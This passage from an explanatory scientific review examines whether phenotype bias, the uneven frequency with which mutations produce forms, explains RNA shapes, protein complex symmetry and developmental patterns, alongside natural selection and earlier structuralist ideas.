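| 126 | 5 | 14,318 | 68 | $10^{12}$ | 68 | 0.92 |

The size of the database can't explain these results. If natural RNA were spread evenly over the $10^{12}$ possible shapes at length 126, nearly all of the 14,318 sequences would have different shapes, but they have only 68 shapes in total. A million random sequences, out of about $7\times10^{75}$ possible, produced all 68. Johnston and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 at length 100 and level 5, though from only 932 natural sequences with 16 or 17 shapes (their paper gives both numbers).

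At length 55, producing all the natural shapes took about 10 million random sequences at level 1, but only about 10,000 at level 5. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues report essentially the same pattern at all five levels. But a match at level 5 shows only that the stems have the same arrangement. Selection could have changed the length of every stem and loop without affecting the match.

The match is weaker for longer strands. Ghaddar and Dingle (2023), in *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns*, also used level 5, with 30,000 random sequences per length. The correlation fell from 0.94 at length 100 to 0.89 at 200, 0.79 at 300 and 0.44 at 400. They think noise is the likely cause, because the number of possible shapes rises to about $10^{45}$ and most frequencies are then estimated from very few sequences. This explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence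 for matching frequencies is much stronger for short RNA.

### Are the predicted shapes right?

These comparisons used ViennaRNA to predict the shapes of both the natural and the random sequences. If the program predicts some shapes too often, the two sets could look more alike than they are.

Dingle, Schaper and Louis checked this against 214 structures that other researchers had determined by experiment. For most of these, the number of stems was within one standard deviation of the average for random sequences of the same length, and far below the average over all possible shapes. The 2021 paper repeated its comparison using structures from Rfam, a database that infers structures by aligning related sequences instead of folding each one, and got similar results. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares ViennaRNA with a very different prediction method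 for sequences of length 12 and finds highly similar frequencies for the 27 most frequent shapes.

These checks make it unlikely that the program creates the pattern. However, the experimental check covers only the number of stems, and none of the 214 structures has *pseudoknots*, which are pairings that cross each other and that ViennaRNA can't predict. The program also doesn't account for a strand starting to fold while the cell is still making it.

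A further simplification is that each sequence gets only one shape, its most stable one. A real strand moves between several, spending more time in those with lower energy. García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin (2023), in *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*, built a map for 12-letter RNA that includes this whole mixture. Martin (2026), in *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*, defines the frequency of a shape $p$ in such a map as

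$$\tilde f_p = \frac{1}{K^L}\sum_g P(p\mid g),$$

where $P(p\mid g)$ is the share of shape $p$ in the mixture for sequence $g$, and $K^L$ is the number of sequences. A sequence that is in one shape 70% of the time and another 30% of the time adds 0.7 to the first sum and 0.3 to the second.

Martin finds that the frequencies of RNA shapes still span several orders of magnitude under this definition. *Probabilistic Genotype-Phenotype Maps Reveal Mutational Robustness of RNA Folding* (2025) takes a similar approach to RNA, disordered magnets and quantum circuits. In an artificial map that Martin built, phenotype bias weakens as the mixtures become more even and vanishes when every sequence produces all phenotypes equally, but RNA is far from that extreme.

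The comparison with natural RNA seems to hold here too, as Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues got similar results when they included other folds that a strand could easily reach through thermal motion. Ghaddar and Dingle explain that individual base pairs form and break, but the coarse shape usually stays about the same.

### What is in the databases

Some sequences in the databases may have no function, in which case selection never acted on their shapes and they would look random anyway. This is a serious problem at length 20, where the 2015 paper used small RNAs from the fruit fly. Dingle, Schaper and Louis say it is unclear how many of these RNAs need a particular shape to work. About 34% of them had no base pairs, compared with 33% of random sequences, but this match is poor evidence about selection.

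The longer sequences are better evidence. At length 55, more than half of the entries were only presumed to be functional. Dingle, Schaper and Louis removed these, leaving 213 sequences, most of which probably need their shape to work. The distribution of neutral set sizes hardly changed.

Related sequences could also distort the results, because copies of one ancestral molecule aren't independent outcomes of evolution. To check, Dingle, Schaper and Louis took one sequence from each category of RNA at length 126. The average exponent for the 61 usable sequences was 51.92, compared with 51.94 for the full set. The 2021 frequency counts are more exposed to this problem, because removing exact duplicates leaves close relatives in. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues argue that a badly skewed database would be unlikely to match random sampling so well. But they do identify one shape that is clearly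 too common, `[[][][]]`, which includes the cloverleaf of transfer RNA, and attribute this to how much researchers have studied it.

### What selection still explains

Natural RNA does differ from random RNA. At length 100, natural strands have 28.9 base pairs on average and random ones 26.3, which Dingle, Schaper and Louis take as a sign of selection for stability. Ghaddar and Dingle trained a classifier to tell natural strands from random ones using only their numbers of pairs, stems, loops, bulges and junctions. Given one strand of each kind, it would rate the natural one as more likely to be natural 72% of the time at length 100 and 86% at length 1,000. It did just as well at length 1,000 when the random strands were shuffled natural sequences, which have the same proportions of the four letters.

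If the greater robustness of frequent shapes helps organisms, selection might favour the same shapes that mutation produces most often. Ghaddar and Dingle accept that both selection and mutation may contribute. But selection for robustness would have to reproduce the shapes' natural frequencies as well as their ranking, and those frequencies are roughly equal to the ones in random sequences. Robustness rises only with the logarithm of frequency, so there is no obvious reason why selecting for it would produce that match.

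Ghaddar and Dingle also think selection is unlikely to have adjusted the folding rules to make useful shapes common, because the rules come from physics and chemistry. Martin's artificial map supports this view, since its bias arises from randomly chosen numbers without any evolution.

The hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA that cuts itself, occurs across all the kingdoms of life and emerged repeatedly when experimenters selected random RNA for self-cutting. Selection explains why such a molecule spreads, but Dingle, Schaper and Louis suggest that the hammerhead has its particular shape because of bias, since its three stems and large neutral set are typical of random sequences 55 nucleotides long. On their account, many common shapes are good enough for a given job, and selection then mostly refines the sequence within a shape.

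The argument is strongest for very rare shapes. At length 126, a shape with a neutral set of $10^{38.6}$ sequences would come up about once in $10^{37}$ random tries, so selection would hardly ever have a chance to act on it. (Evolution doesn't sample sequences at random, but in simulated RNA populations the rate at which a shape appears does follow its frequency.)

Frequencies among the common shapes vary by four or five orders of magnitude, and selection has plenty of opportunity to favor some over others. The close match between natural and random frequencies among these shapes suggests that fitness differences between them are small or cancel out over many functions and environments. None of these comparisons measured fitness, so this remains an inference. Dingle, Schaper and Louis think an efficient ten-stem ribozyme is probably possible, and they suggest searching for undiscovered ribozymes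 by artificial methods. If the rare shapes work badly, selection would help explain their absence.

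## Symmetry in protein complexes

Many proteins work by binding to other proteins, and the complexes they form are often symmetric. Johnston and colleagues argue that this is because mutations produce symmetric complexes more often, since these take less information to specify. Their explanation is an alternative to those of structural biologists, who have proposed various possible benefits of symmetry. They compared natural complexes with ones that evolved in a simulation where they set the fitness of every shape.

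### Subunits and interfaces

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a compact shape. Two proteins can form a complex if a patch on the surface of one sticks to a patch on the other. Each protein is then a *subunit*, and the two touching patches form an *interface*. *Multimerization* (2022), a textbook chapter, estimates that about 60% of characterised proteins form such complexes. Complexes whose subunits all come from the same gene (*homomers*) are about twice as common as mixed ones.

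Two identical subunits can bind through the same patch on each, with one subunit rotated 180° relative to the other (an *isologous* interface), or through two different patches (a *heterologous* interface). A chain of subunits joined by heterologous interfaces closes into a ring if the angle is right. Four identical subunits can therefore form a cyclic complex, with one heterologous interface repeated four times, or a dihedral complex, with two different isologous interfaces that each occur twice.

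A symmetric complex needs few distinct interfaces because it uses each one repeatedly. A ring of six identical subunits needs only one. If no two contacts are alike, six subunits need at least five interfaces to hold together, and each has to evolve separately. The symmetry of a protein complex is always rotational. Jakubowski explains in *Biochemistry* that amino acids come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirror image would need the form that proteins don't use.

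### The polyomino model

The polyomino model replaces proteins with square tiles on a grid. Each side of a tile has a number, and 1 sticks to 2, 3 sticks to 4, and so on, except for two numbers that stick to nothing. The genome is a string of bits that lists the numbers on every tile. Johnston and colleagues mostly used genomes with 16 tiles and 64 possible numbers per side, which takes $16\times4\times6=384$ bits. The computer turns a genome into a shape as follows:

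1. Place a copy of the first tile on an empty grid.
2. Find every empty square where some tile, in some orientation, would stick to a tile already in place.
3. Choose one of these options at random and add the tile.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more fits.

The finished shape is the phenotype. The computer builds each genome's shape 20 times and rejects the genome if the results differ or the shape grows beyond a 16 × 16 grid.

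If the first tile has a 1 and a 2 on neighbouring sides and nothing sticky on the other two, each new copy attaches at a quarter turn to the last, and the fourth completes a 2 × 2 square. The other 15 tiles never attach as long as none of them has a 1 or a 2, which holds for about 15% of the ways to number them. Most of the genome is then nearly unconstrained, so very many genomes produce this square.

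### Evolution with every 16-tile shape equally fit

Johnston and colleagues evolved populations of 100 genomes, with an average of one mutation per ten genomes in each generation. A shape of $s$ tiles had fitness

$$\frac{1}{|s-16|+1},$$

so all 16-tile shapes had the maximum fitness of 1, shapes with 15 or 17 tiles had 1/2, and so on. Rejected genomes had a fitness of zero. Selection therefore favoured 16 tiles but didn't favour any 16-tile shape over another.

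These genomes can produce all 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes, of which only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that fixed (spread through the whole population), roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

To find out where this preference came from, Johnston and colleagues generated $10^8$ random genomes and counted how often each shape appeared. A 16-tile shape's frequency in this sample closely predicted how often it fixed in the evolving populations. Other mutation rates and target sizes gave similar results, as did runs in which every shape had a random fitness. But each of these runs used new random fitnesses, so they don't show what would happen if asymmetric shapes had a consistent advantage.

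The simulated populations also changed only by point mutations. *Sequence Spaces, Populations and Evolution* (2026), a German Physical Society session programme, includes a talk by Manuela Giraud and Nora Martin on insertions and deletions in three models, including a toy model of protein assembly. They found that these larger mutations preserve the phenotype more often than expected and change which phenotypes later mutations can reach.

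### The Protein Data Bank

Johnston and colleagues studied 34,287 real protein complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. They sorted the complexes into 120 topologies, or patterns of binding between subunits, and measured complexity by counting interface types. A heterologous interface counts as two because it needs two different patches, and an isologous interface counts as one.

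Among complexes with six subunits, the most frequent topologies all had few interface types. The complexes were also much more symmetric than the set of all possible arrangements. On their own, these patterns are weak evidence for bias, because every theory of why symmetry is common predicts them.

The rate at which frequency falls as complexity rises is more telling, because it was very similar for the proteins and the randomly sampled polyominoes. Johnston and colleagues drew the upper bound on frequency for both with $a=0.75$ and $b=0$. Under that bound, ten more interface types lower the highest possible frequency about 180-fold. They acknowledge that such a close match between proteins and such a simple model is probably partly due to chance.

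The archive is also limited to structures that researchers have managed to determine, and *Multimerization* notes that complicated proteins are harder to characterise. This could make simple complexes look more common than they are in nature.

### Symmetry and economy in three dimensions

Agrawal and colleagues extended the random sampling to cubes. Allowing up to five kinds of cube and 31 numbers for the faces gives more than $10^{62}$ sets of rules, and they tried a billion of them. Only 1.7% reliably built a single finite shape, compared with 38% in a two-dimensional version, and more than half of that 1.7% produced just one cube.

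The bias among larger shapes was extreme. There are about $10^{14}$ ways to join 20 cubes, and only one has all 48 symmetries of a cube. About one in 30 of the successful rule sets for 20-cube shapes produced that one. Half of these rule sets produced one of just 29 shapes, all symmetric.

Agrawal and colleagues also found shapes with the same symmetry but very different frequencies. A flat square of four cubes and a straight rod of four cubes both have 16 symmetries, yet the square was the most common four-cube shape and the rod was the rarest. All four positions in the square are equivalent, so one kind of cube can fill them. In the rod, the ends differ from the middle. The two middle cubes must also differ from each other, because otherwise they would meet at identical faces, which don't stick. The rod therefore needs three kinds of cube.

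A shape can also be built from few kinds of parts without being very symmetric. In a T made of four cubes, the stem and the two side arms aren't equivalent by symmetry, but one kind of cube can serve for all three because each attaches to the centre in the same way. The frequency of a shape therefore depends on how often it can reuse the same parts, and symmetry matters to the extent that it allows this reuse.

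### Advantages of symmetry

Most explanations of symmetry in proteins involve selection. *Emergence of symmetry in homooligomeric biological assemblies* (André, Strauss and colleagues, 2008) lists several proposed benefits, including more efficient folding, less aggregation, easier regulation and greater adaptability. *Extent of Structural Asymmetry in Homodimeric Proteins* cites a review by Goodsell and Olson for two more, stability and cooperation between binding sites.

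A closed symmetric complex has no sticky ends, so it stops growing. This matters because some proteins cause disease when they keep joining together. But symmetry can also make this aggregation more likely. According to the research blog Blopig, a mutation that adds a sticky patch to a single protein may only join it to another copy, but in a symmetric complex the same mutation can put patches on opposite sides, and the complexes then stack into a fibre that keeps growing. *Multimerization* reports that changing a single surface amino acid in proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* often made them assemble into much larger structures.

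**Binding energy.** An isologous interface contains every contact twice, because turning the pair of subunits halfway round swaps them. Jacques Monod and colleagues pointed out in 1965 that one favourable mutation therefore counts double. *Multimerization* gives formulas that show how much this can matter. If single subunits have concentration $[A]$, the share of units that are pairs is

$$p=\frac{[A]}{K_D+[A]},\qquad K_D=e^{-\Delta E/RT},$$

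where $\Delta E$ is the energy needed to pull a pair apart and $RT$, the energy of random thermal motion, is about 0.6 kcal/mol. At a concentration of one micromole per litre, contacts worth 5 kcal/mol keep only about 0.4% of the units in pairs. Having the same contacts twice, for 10 kcal/mol, raises this to 94%.

*Multimerization* doubts that Monod's argument is enough, because an isologous interface has half as many sites where a helpful mutation can occur, and a harmful mutation counts double just as a helpful one does. The chapter favours the view that mutations in general stabilise symmetric arrangements more readily than asymmetric ones. In André and colleagues' related account, selection can act on a complex only if enough of it forms, so its subunits must already bind strongly. Symmetric arrangements are especially common among the strongest binders, even when the surfaces are random.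 Selection for strong binding is therefore enough to produce symmetry, because of the physics of the surfaces.

A virus with a short genome can't encode many different shell proteins, so reusing one protein could itself be an advantage. Agrawal and colleagues cite Francis Crick and James Watson's 1956 work on small viruses among the adaptive explanations for symmetry. But this economy could also matter without benefiting the organism. *Theory, Design and Characterization of Protein Symmetry Combination Materials* (Laniado, 2020) describes symmetry as a simpler route for evolving large assemblies, because it limits the number of distinct interactions they need.

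The same ambiguity affects folding. Wolynes (1996), in *Symmetry and the energy landscapes of biomolecules*, argues that fast-folding sequences are much easier to find if the structure is symmetric. Fast folding may be useful, but how easy these sequences are to find depends on how many of them there are.

### Telling the explanations apart

Complexes with four identical subunits can have cyclic or dihedral symmetry. Both forms have the same number of rotational symmetries, and Johnston and colleagues' measure gives both a complexity of two. Yet *Multimerization* reports that dihedral complexes are about ten times as common where both forms are possible. An advantage for isologous binding can explain this difference, but the amount of symmetry and the number of interface types can't. Johnston and colleagues say that earlier work on the polyomino model also explains the preference. But in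 the version they used for the 16-tile runs, tile edges bind only if their numbers differ, so isologous interfaces can't occur.

Another test would compare complexes that are equally symmetric but need different numbers of interfaces, like the square and the rod. If complexes are common because symmetry itself helps, these should be about equally common. If they are common because they are easy to specify, the ones with fewer interfaces should be more common.

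*Multimerization* reports that the same enzyme may work alone in some bacteria, in pairs in others and in fours in still others. Among proteins whose complexes are known from several species, about 36% have different interfaces in different species. This suggests that the exact arrangement often has little effect on the organism's fitness. It doesn't show that symmetric and asymmetric complexes work equally well, because many of the alternatives are themselves symmetric.

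A more direct experiment would mutate proteins at random and record which complexes form before selection can act. If bias explains the symmetry of natural complexes, the new ones should already be symmetric, and if selection explains it, they should be less symmetric than natural ones. Measuring how well cells grow with symmetric and asymmetric versions of the same complex would then show how much selection adds. André and colleagues' account also predicts symmetry before selection for function, so checking it would require varying binding energy and the number of interfaces separately.

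### The yeast cell cycle

Besides shapes, Johnston and colleagues looked for simplicity in the output of an existing model of how budding yeast controls cell division. The model has 60 equations and 156 parameters. They generated five million sets of parameters by multiplying each parameter's natural value by a random factor between 0.25 and 2. For each set, they recorded the rises and falls in the concentration of one key molecular complex, as Dingle and colleagues did for the body clock.

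Simple patterns were exponentially more common than complex ones, and the natural pattern was both the simplest and the most frequent. The paper suggests that this bias played a key role in how the network arose, but accepts that many of the other patterns may not work in a living cell. Every sample was a variation on the natural network, which makes the result less surprising. It shows that changes to this network's parameters tend to give simple behaviour, but does not show how common that behaviour is among other possible networks.

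### Useful asymmetry in brains

Ocklenburg and Mundorf, in *Symmetry and asymmetry in biological structures*, found the argument about symmetry compelling but "too one-sided", because complex structures can also face pressure to be asymmetric. Their main example is the human brain. In a study of the cortex, 91.1% of regions differed significantly in surface area between the left and right sides, and 76.5% differed in thickness. They argue that giving the two sides different jobs makes multitasking easier, saves energy by avoiding duplication, and stops them from interfering with each other's control of movement.

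These percentages don't indicate how large the differences are. According to *Asymmetry in the Central Nervous System*, the study scanned 17,141 people, enough to detect very small differences. *The Evolution of Lateralized Brain Circuits* points out that a picture of a brain is hard to tell from its mirror image. It also suggests that the overall symmetry of animal bodies is adaptive because left and right make essentially no difference in the world a freely moving animal encounters.

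Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, agree that asymmetry can be useful. Even protein complexes deviate slightly from perfect symmetry, partly because perfect symmetry would force unnatural bonds and angles at the interfaces. They add that their theory predicts simplicity, of which symmetry is a special case. For example, the branching of lungs and blood vessels follows a simple rule but need not be symmetric.

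They make two predictions about the balance between bias and selection. Earlier forms should be simpler than later ones, because evolution needs time to find rare forms that may be better adapted, and random mutations should tend to produce simpler structures. For the second prediction, they cite mammalian teeth and the leaves of flowering plants, where mutations more often lead to simpler forms than to more complex ones.

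The first prediction doesn't separate bias from selection very well, since selection could also build complex forms gradually from simple ones. The second is more useful because it concerns what mutations produce before selection acts. But random damage to a complicated structure might simplify it under any theory. A stronger test would be to predict how often each form arises, as the RNA studies did for shapes.

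## Earlier arguments that form comes from growth and self-organisation

Long before anyone could count RNA shapes, some biologists, known as *structuralists*, argued that natural selection gets too much credit for the forms of living things. They held that physics and the way embryos grow determine which forms can appear, and that selection only affects which of those survive. Hugo de Vries complained early in the twentieth century that natural selection explains the survival of the fittest but not their arrival. Phenotype bias is a similar idea, but the structuralists relied mostly on examples and general models and did not count how often each form arises.

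### Physical forces and generic forms

The Scottish zoologist D'Arcy Thompson looked for physical causes of biological shapes in *On Growth and Form* (1917). Surface tension tends to make a very small cell round, as it does a water drop, by pulling it towards the smallest possible surface. Thompson also drew a grid over the outline of a porcupinefish, bent the grid smoothly, and got something close to an ocean sunfish. He took this to suggest that a single change in growth across the whole body could turn one form into the other, without a separate adaptation for each part. *The Logic of Monsters* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's summary of Thompson's view, that physical forces shape organisms directly and genes only supply the raw materials.

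Brian Goodwin, a later structuralist, and Gerry Webster argued in 1982 that evolutionary theory had no adequate account of how forms are produced. Goodwin's own account used *generic forms*, which a growth process produces across a wide range of conditions. One of his examples was *Acetabularia*, a large single-celled alga that grows rings of fine branches and later sheds them. The rings have no obvious use, but they appear readily in a model of the cell's calcium and wall mechanics.

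Goodwin also came close to an argument about frequency. Leaves grow around a stem in a few standard arrangements, and the spiral is by far the most common. In *How the Leopard Changed Its Spots* (1994), he suggested that the frequency of each arrangement may simply reflect how likely the growth process is to produce it.

### Alberch's monsters

Pere Alberch (1954–1998), a Catalan biologist, looked for the rules of development in deformed animals because they show what development tends to produce. Deformities follow regular patterns. Two-headed vertebrates are fairly common among deformed animals, while three-headed ones are very rare, and conjoined twins fall into the same three basic types in humans and in the fish *Fundulus*. Selection is a poor explanation for these patterns because it works strongly against animals with deformities. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024), in *The legacy and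 evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, stress that Alberch didn't expect such animals to found new species.

*Two Concepts of Constraint* (Amundson, 1994) discusses a thought experiment that Alberch proposed in 1982. Suppose two measurements fully describe an animal's form. If we plot all known animals by these measurements, they form clusters with large gaps between them. The gaps might contain forms that selection has eliminated, or forms that development can't produce. To find out which, we could take the animals from one cluster, induce as many mutations in them as possible, and let them breed for many generations with as little selection as possible. If selection made the gaps, the descendants should fill them, but Alberch expected most of the gaps to remain.

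Without an experiment like this, a gap is only weak evidence that the missing forms never arise, or that they arise but don't survive. In *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) compared silhouettes of 944 living specimens with 15,389 artificial shapes, by how densely and how unevenly each shape fills space. The living forms covered only about 0.04% of the range (the standard deviation is as large as the estimate). Highly uneven shapes, such as a compact body surrounded by very sparse, thin appendages, were mostly missing. Dera and colleagues attribute this to physical, metabolic and developmental limits. But the percentage depends on which artificial shapes they drew, and the comparison can't by itself separate the two explanations.

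Alberch later represented development as a space divided into regions. Each point is one setting of developmental quantities, such as how fast cells divide or how strongly they stick together, and each region contains all the settings that produce the same form. A form with a large region tends to be stable, but a small change near a border can abruptly produce a different form. The area of a region corresponds to the size of a neutral set, and its link with stability resembles the link between frequency and robustness in the ten-bit map. But Alberch's diagram was hypothetical, with two unnamed quantities and six forms, so it couldn't predict actual frequencies.

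### Lost toes in frogs and salamanders

In the early 1980s, Alberch and Emily Gale experimented on the hind feet of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* and the axolotl, a salamander. Both normally have five toes on each hind foot. Alberch and Gale anaesthetised the larvae, pricked the left limb bud in four places, and covered it for 25 minutes with filter paper soaked in colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. The right foot developed normally and served as a comparison. They also repeated the procedure without the drug to check the effect of handling. More than 90% of the animals survived.

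In both species, about a third of the treated feet lost a toe. The frogs lost toe 1, the innermost, much more often than any other, and the axolotls lost only toe 5. Similarly, frog species that evolved fewer toes tend to lack the first, while salamander species that evolved fewer toes lack the fifth, or the fourth and fifth.

The two groups differ because their toes form in a different order. Toe 1 forms last in frogs, and toe 5 forms last in salamanders. *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* gives the general rule that the last toe to form is the first to disappear. Alberch and Gale concluded that the number of toes depends on how many cells the limb bud has. Mutations that affect how cells divide, stick together or move could all reduce the number of cells, which means that many different genetic changes would remove the same toe.

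This is good evidence that development affects which toe disappears, because the experiment reproduced the natural pattern in two groups that lose toes from opposite sides of the foot. But it doesn't measure how often mutations remove each toe, since Alberch and Gale used a single drug that they knew would shrink the limb. Selection may also start the process by favouring smaller salamanders, and development may then determine which toe they lose. *Digits Lost or Gained?* reports toe loss in five of the ten salamander families, though in fairly few species, and notes that Alberch and Gale linked it to the evolution of small bodies.

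Sánchez Arteaga describes a bolder conclusion by Alberch, who reasoned that if selection were the main cause of form, the drug should have produced an unrestricted variety of deformities. This doesn't follow, because a biologist can believe that selection explains most adaptations without believing that every variation is equally likely. The experiment counts only against the second belief.

Frietson Galis and colleagues objected that when toes are lost in evolution, they usually begin to form and are then destroyed. They argued that animals keep five toes because mutations that change the number have harmful side effects elsewhere in the body. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller replied that Galis and colleagues address why toe number rarely changes, whereas Alberch wanted to explain why frogs and salamanders lose different toes. They added that a toe could start to form and then stop growing because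 it has too few dividing cells, which would still fit Alberch's explanation.

### Kauffman's order for free

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, asked how much order a network of genes would have without design or selection. In 1969 he introduced what are now called *random Boolean networks*. A network has $N$ genes, each either on (1) or off (0). Each gene takes inputs from $K$ randomly chosen genes and has a random rule that gives its next state for each of the $2^K$ combinations of inputs. The wiring and rules then stay fixed, and all the genes update together.

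A network has only $2^N$ possible states, so it must eventually return to a state it has been in before. From then on it repeats the same cycle. Suppose gene A turns on when B and C are both on, B when A or C is on, and C when A or B is on. If all three genes are off, they stay off. The states 001 and 010 alternate. The other five states all end at 111, which doesn't change. This network therefore has three cycles, two of them just a single state, and a random starting state leads to them with probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8.

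In large networks, the behaviour depends heavily on $K$. Suppose we flip the state of one gene. On average, $K$ genes take an input from it, and a random rule gives a different output for the changed input half the time. The average number of genes affected after $t$ steps is therefore about

$$\left(\frac{K}{2}\right)^t$$

for as long as the change has reached only a small part of the network. With $K=1$, the effect soon dies out. With $K=3$, it reaches about 58 genes after ten steps. At $K=2$, which is the boundary, a change neither grows nor shrinks on average. Kauffman found that most genes in such networks settle into a fixed state while the rest run through fairly short cycles. He called this "order for free", because nearly any large network with so few connections has it without selection.

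Kauffman proposed that each stable cycle corresponds to a type of cell. In his simulations at $K=2$, the number of cycles grew roughly as $\sqrt N$. Biologists then thought humans had about 100,000 genes, which would give about 316 cycles, not far from the roughly 250 known types of human cell.

The square-root law was an artefact of sampling. Kauffman ran each network from a limited number of random starting states, which tends to miss cycles that few states lead to. In 2001, Sven Bilke and Fredrik Sjunnesson checked every state in networks of up to 32 genes and found that the number of cycles grew roughly in proportion to $N$. Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved in 2003 that the average number eventually grows faster than any power of $N$. The estimated number of human genes has also fallen, to about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The match with cell types therefore no longer supports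 the theory. The argument about how changes spread is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the number of cycles.

*Bioattractors* (Jaeger and Monk, 2014) proposes describing a genotype-phenotype map by the stable behaviours of the underlying system and the starting states that lead to each. If the wiring and rules are the genotype, a neutral set contains all the networks that produce a given behaviour. Kauffman's cycles come from different starting states of one network, so the number of starting states that lead to a cycle isn't the size of a neutral set.

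### Selection on development itself

Gould and Richard Lewontin brought many of these disputes to a wider audience in 1979 with *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that unavoidably form where a dome rests on arches. In St Mark's in Venice, they hold mosaics that fit so well that a viewer could mistakenly think the spaces exist for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake about organisms, and that when one adaptive explanation of a trait fails, biologists look for another and rarely question whether the trait is an adaptation at all.

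*Adaptationists*, who explain most traits by selection, replied that they already allow for constraints. In an example Amundson gives from research on how animals find food, a bird may choose poor food over rich food because it can't see the difference. Biologists would have no reason to look for this constraint if they hadn't worked out the best choice. Amundson answers that adaptationists here treat a constraint as something that makes an organism less well adapted, whereas developmental biologists are trying to explain form. Alberch's plot of animal forms has no axis for fitness, and a limit on form need not make any animal worse off.

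A more serious reply is that selection also shapes development. Genes affect how embryos grow, so selection may have produced the rules of growth that structuralists offer as an alternative to it. For example, the order in which a salamander's toes form could be an old adaptation.

Structuralists can answer that selection can't change the laws of physics. Ghaddar and Dingle say much the same about the rules of RNA folding. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller describe a recent version of this argument, called *inherency*. On this view, clusters of cells form hollow spheres, rods and layers through ordinary physical processes, and genes may only later make these forms reliable. The argument works best for simple shapes and is less convincing for the order of toe formation, which differs between frogs and salamanders even though the same physics applies to both.

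Alberch himself gave selection a larger role in *Del gen al fenotipo* (1991). He proposed that early multicellular life went through a period of selection among whole developmental systems, and that the few that survived had the right balance between stability and the ability to produce variation. He thought these systems had stayed essentially fixed for the last 500 million years, while evolution changed the timing and speed of growth within them.

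*Evolutionary patterns in ontogenetic transformation* (Alberch and Blanco, 1996) gives an example of timing changing in this way. Some fire salamanders spend two years as larvae in mountain lakes. In another population, the young complete their change to the adult form inside the mother and are born in less than a year. Yet the skull bones harden in the same order in both populations. Because the comparison is within one species, we can infer little from it about the past 500 million years, but it shows that the timing of development can change a great deal while its sequence stays the same.

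Bias and selection can therefore both be part of the explanation. Even if selection originally set the order in which toes form, that order still affects which toe a small foot is likely to lose.

### Constraint, generic order and frequency bias

A widely used 1985 definition by John Maynard Smith and colleagues, including Alberch and Kauffman, counts both "biases on the production of variant phenotypes" and "limitations on phenotypic variability" as developmental constraints. *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints* (Wagner, 2011) also includes both. But showing that a form is impossible takes different evidence from showing that it is rare, so it helps to use the word *constraint* only when some form can't arise at all. For example, no choice of weights makes the single unit described earlier always output 1. One counterexample is enough to disprove a constraint in this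 sense, which is different from the sense in which a site in a sequence is constrained.

*Generic order* means that most systems in a class behave alike, as most large networks with $K=2$ do. To explain a real organism this way, we also have to show that it is typical of its class. Kauffman's result alone doesn't show this, because selection could have made the organism atypical.

*Frequency bias* means that the outputs of a single map arise at measurably different rates, even if all of them are possible. All eleven phenotypes in the ten-bit map can occur, but half of the genomes produce the same one. A bias can be generic even if the favoured outputs are not. For example, most random tables in the multiply-and-threshold map would probably give a strong bias, but each would favour different outputs.

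To predict how common each form should be, researchers need an explicit map and a measure over its inputs, such as equal weight for every RNA sequence. They can then test the prediction against nature, as the RNA studies did. Alberch and Gale's idea was also testable, since the drug could have removed toes other than the ones they predicted. But without a map from genes to feet, they couldn't predict how many times more often mutations would remove one toe than another.

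The measure assumes that all mutations occur at equal rates. Real mutations don't, and modern studies of mutation bias measure how much this matters. Most organs also have no explicit map from genotype to phenotype. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller single out a computer model of mammalian teeth, based on interactions between genes and cells, as one of the most fruitful attempts to build one.

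## The arrival of the frequent

De Vries complained in *Species and Varieties* (1904) that natural selection can't explain "the arrival of the fittest." To answer him, a theory of evolution has to explain how random mutation reaches useful new forms and how long that takes.

### Networks of neutral genotypes

Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist who borrowed de Vries's phrase for the title of a 2014 book, explained how mutation can reach so many new forms even when most mutations to a genotype change nothing. He argued that although this robustness leaves few mutations that could produce anything new, robust phenotypes also have large neutral sets. Drift through such a set keeps bringing new phenotypes within reach, as it does in the ten-bit map.

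In the biomorphs, a mutation raises or lowers one of the nine genes by one step, so a genotype has at most 18 neighbours. But Martin and colleagues found that one shape of medium frequency could turn into 261 others across its whole neutral set. The shortest route from a dot to a beetle-like figure took 13 mutations, and a random walk would follow that exact route about once in $2\times10^{16}$ attempts. Another route used neutral mutations to pass through fewer intermediate shapes. Selection could guide a population along this route more easily, because fewer changes of shape had to be improvements.

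In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) start from the same networks but ask how soon each reachable phenotype appears. They find that the waiting times differ by many orders of magnitude, so a reachable phenotype may never appear.

### Deriving the waiting time

The model has $N$ asexual individuals, each with a genome of $L$ sites. In every generation, $N$ parents drawn in proportion to fitness each leave one offspring, and each site mutates with probability $\mu$. Suppose every individual has phenotype $q$, and let $\phi$ be the probability that a mutation changes $q$ to another phenotype $p$.

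1. The population produces about $NL\mu$ mutations per generation.
2. A share $\phi$ of them turn $q$ into $p$, so $p$ arises $NL\mu\phi$ times per generation on average.
3. If these events are independent, the chance of no $p$ in $t$ generations is $e^{-NL\mu\phi t}$.
4. The average wait is therefore $1/(NL\mu\phi)$. The median wait, by which $p$ has an even chance of having appeared, is

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{NL\mu\phi}.$$

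The formula doesn't include the fitness of $p$, because selection can't favour a phenotype that no individual has yet. If $p$ would be an advantage only for a period much shorter than $T$, the population probably won't produce it in that time.

In the ten-bit map, a population of 1,000 with $\mu=10^{-5}$ has one mutation every ten generations. If every individual starts with no leading 1s, the phenotype with one leading 1 has $\phi=1/20$ and takes 200 generations to appear on average, while the phenotype with ten leading 1s has $\phi=1/5{,}120$ and takes 51,200.

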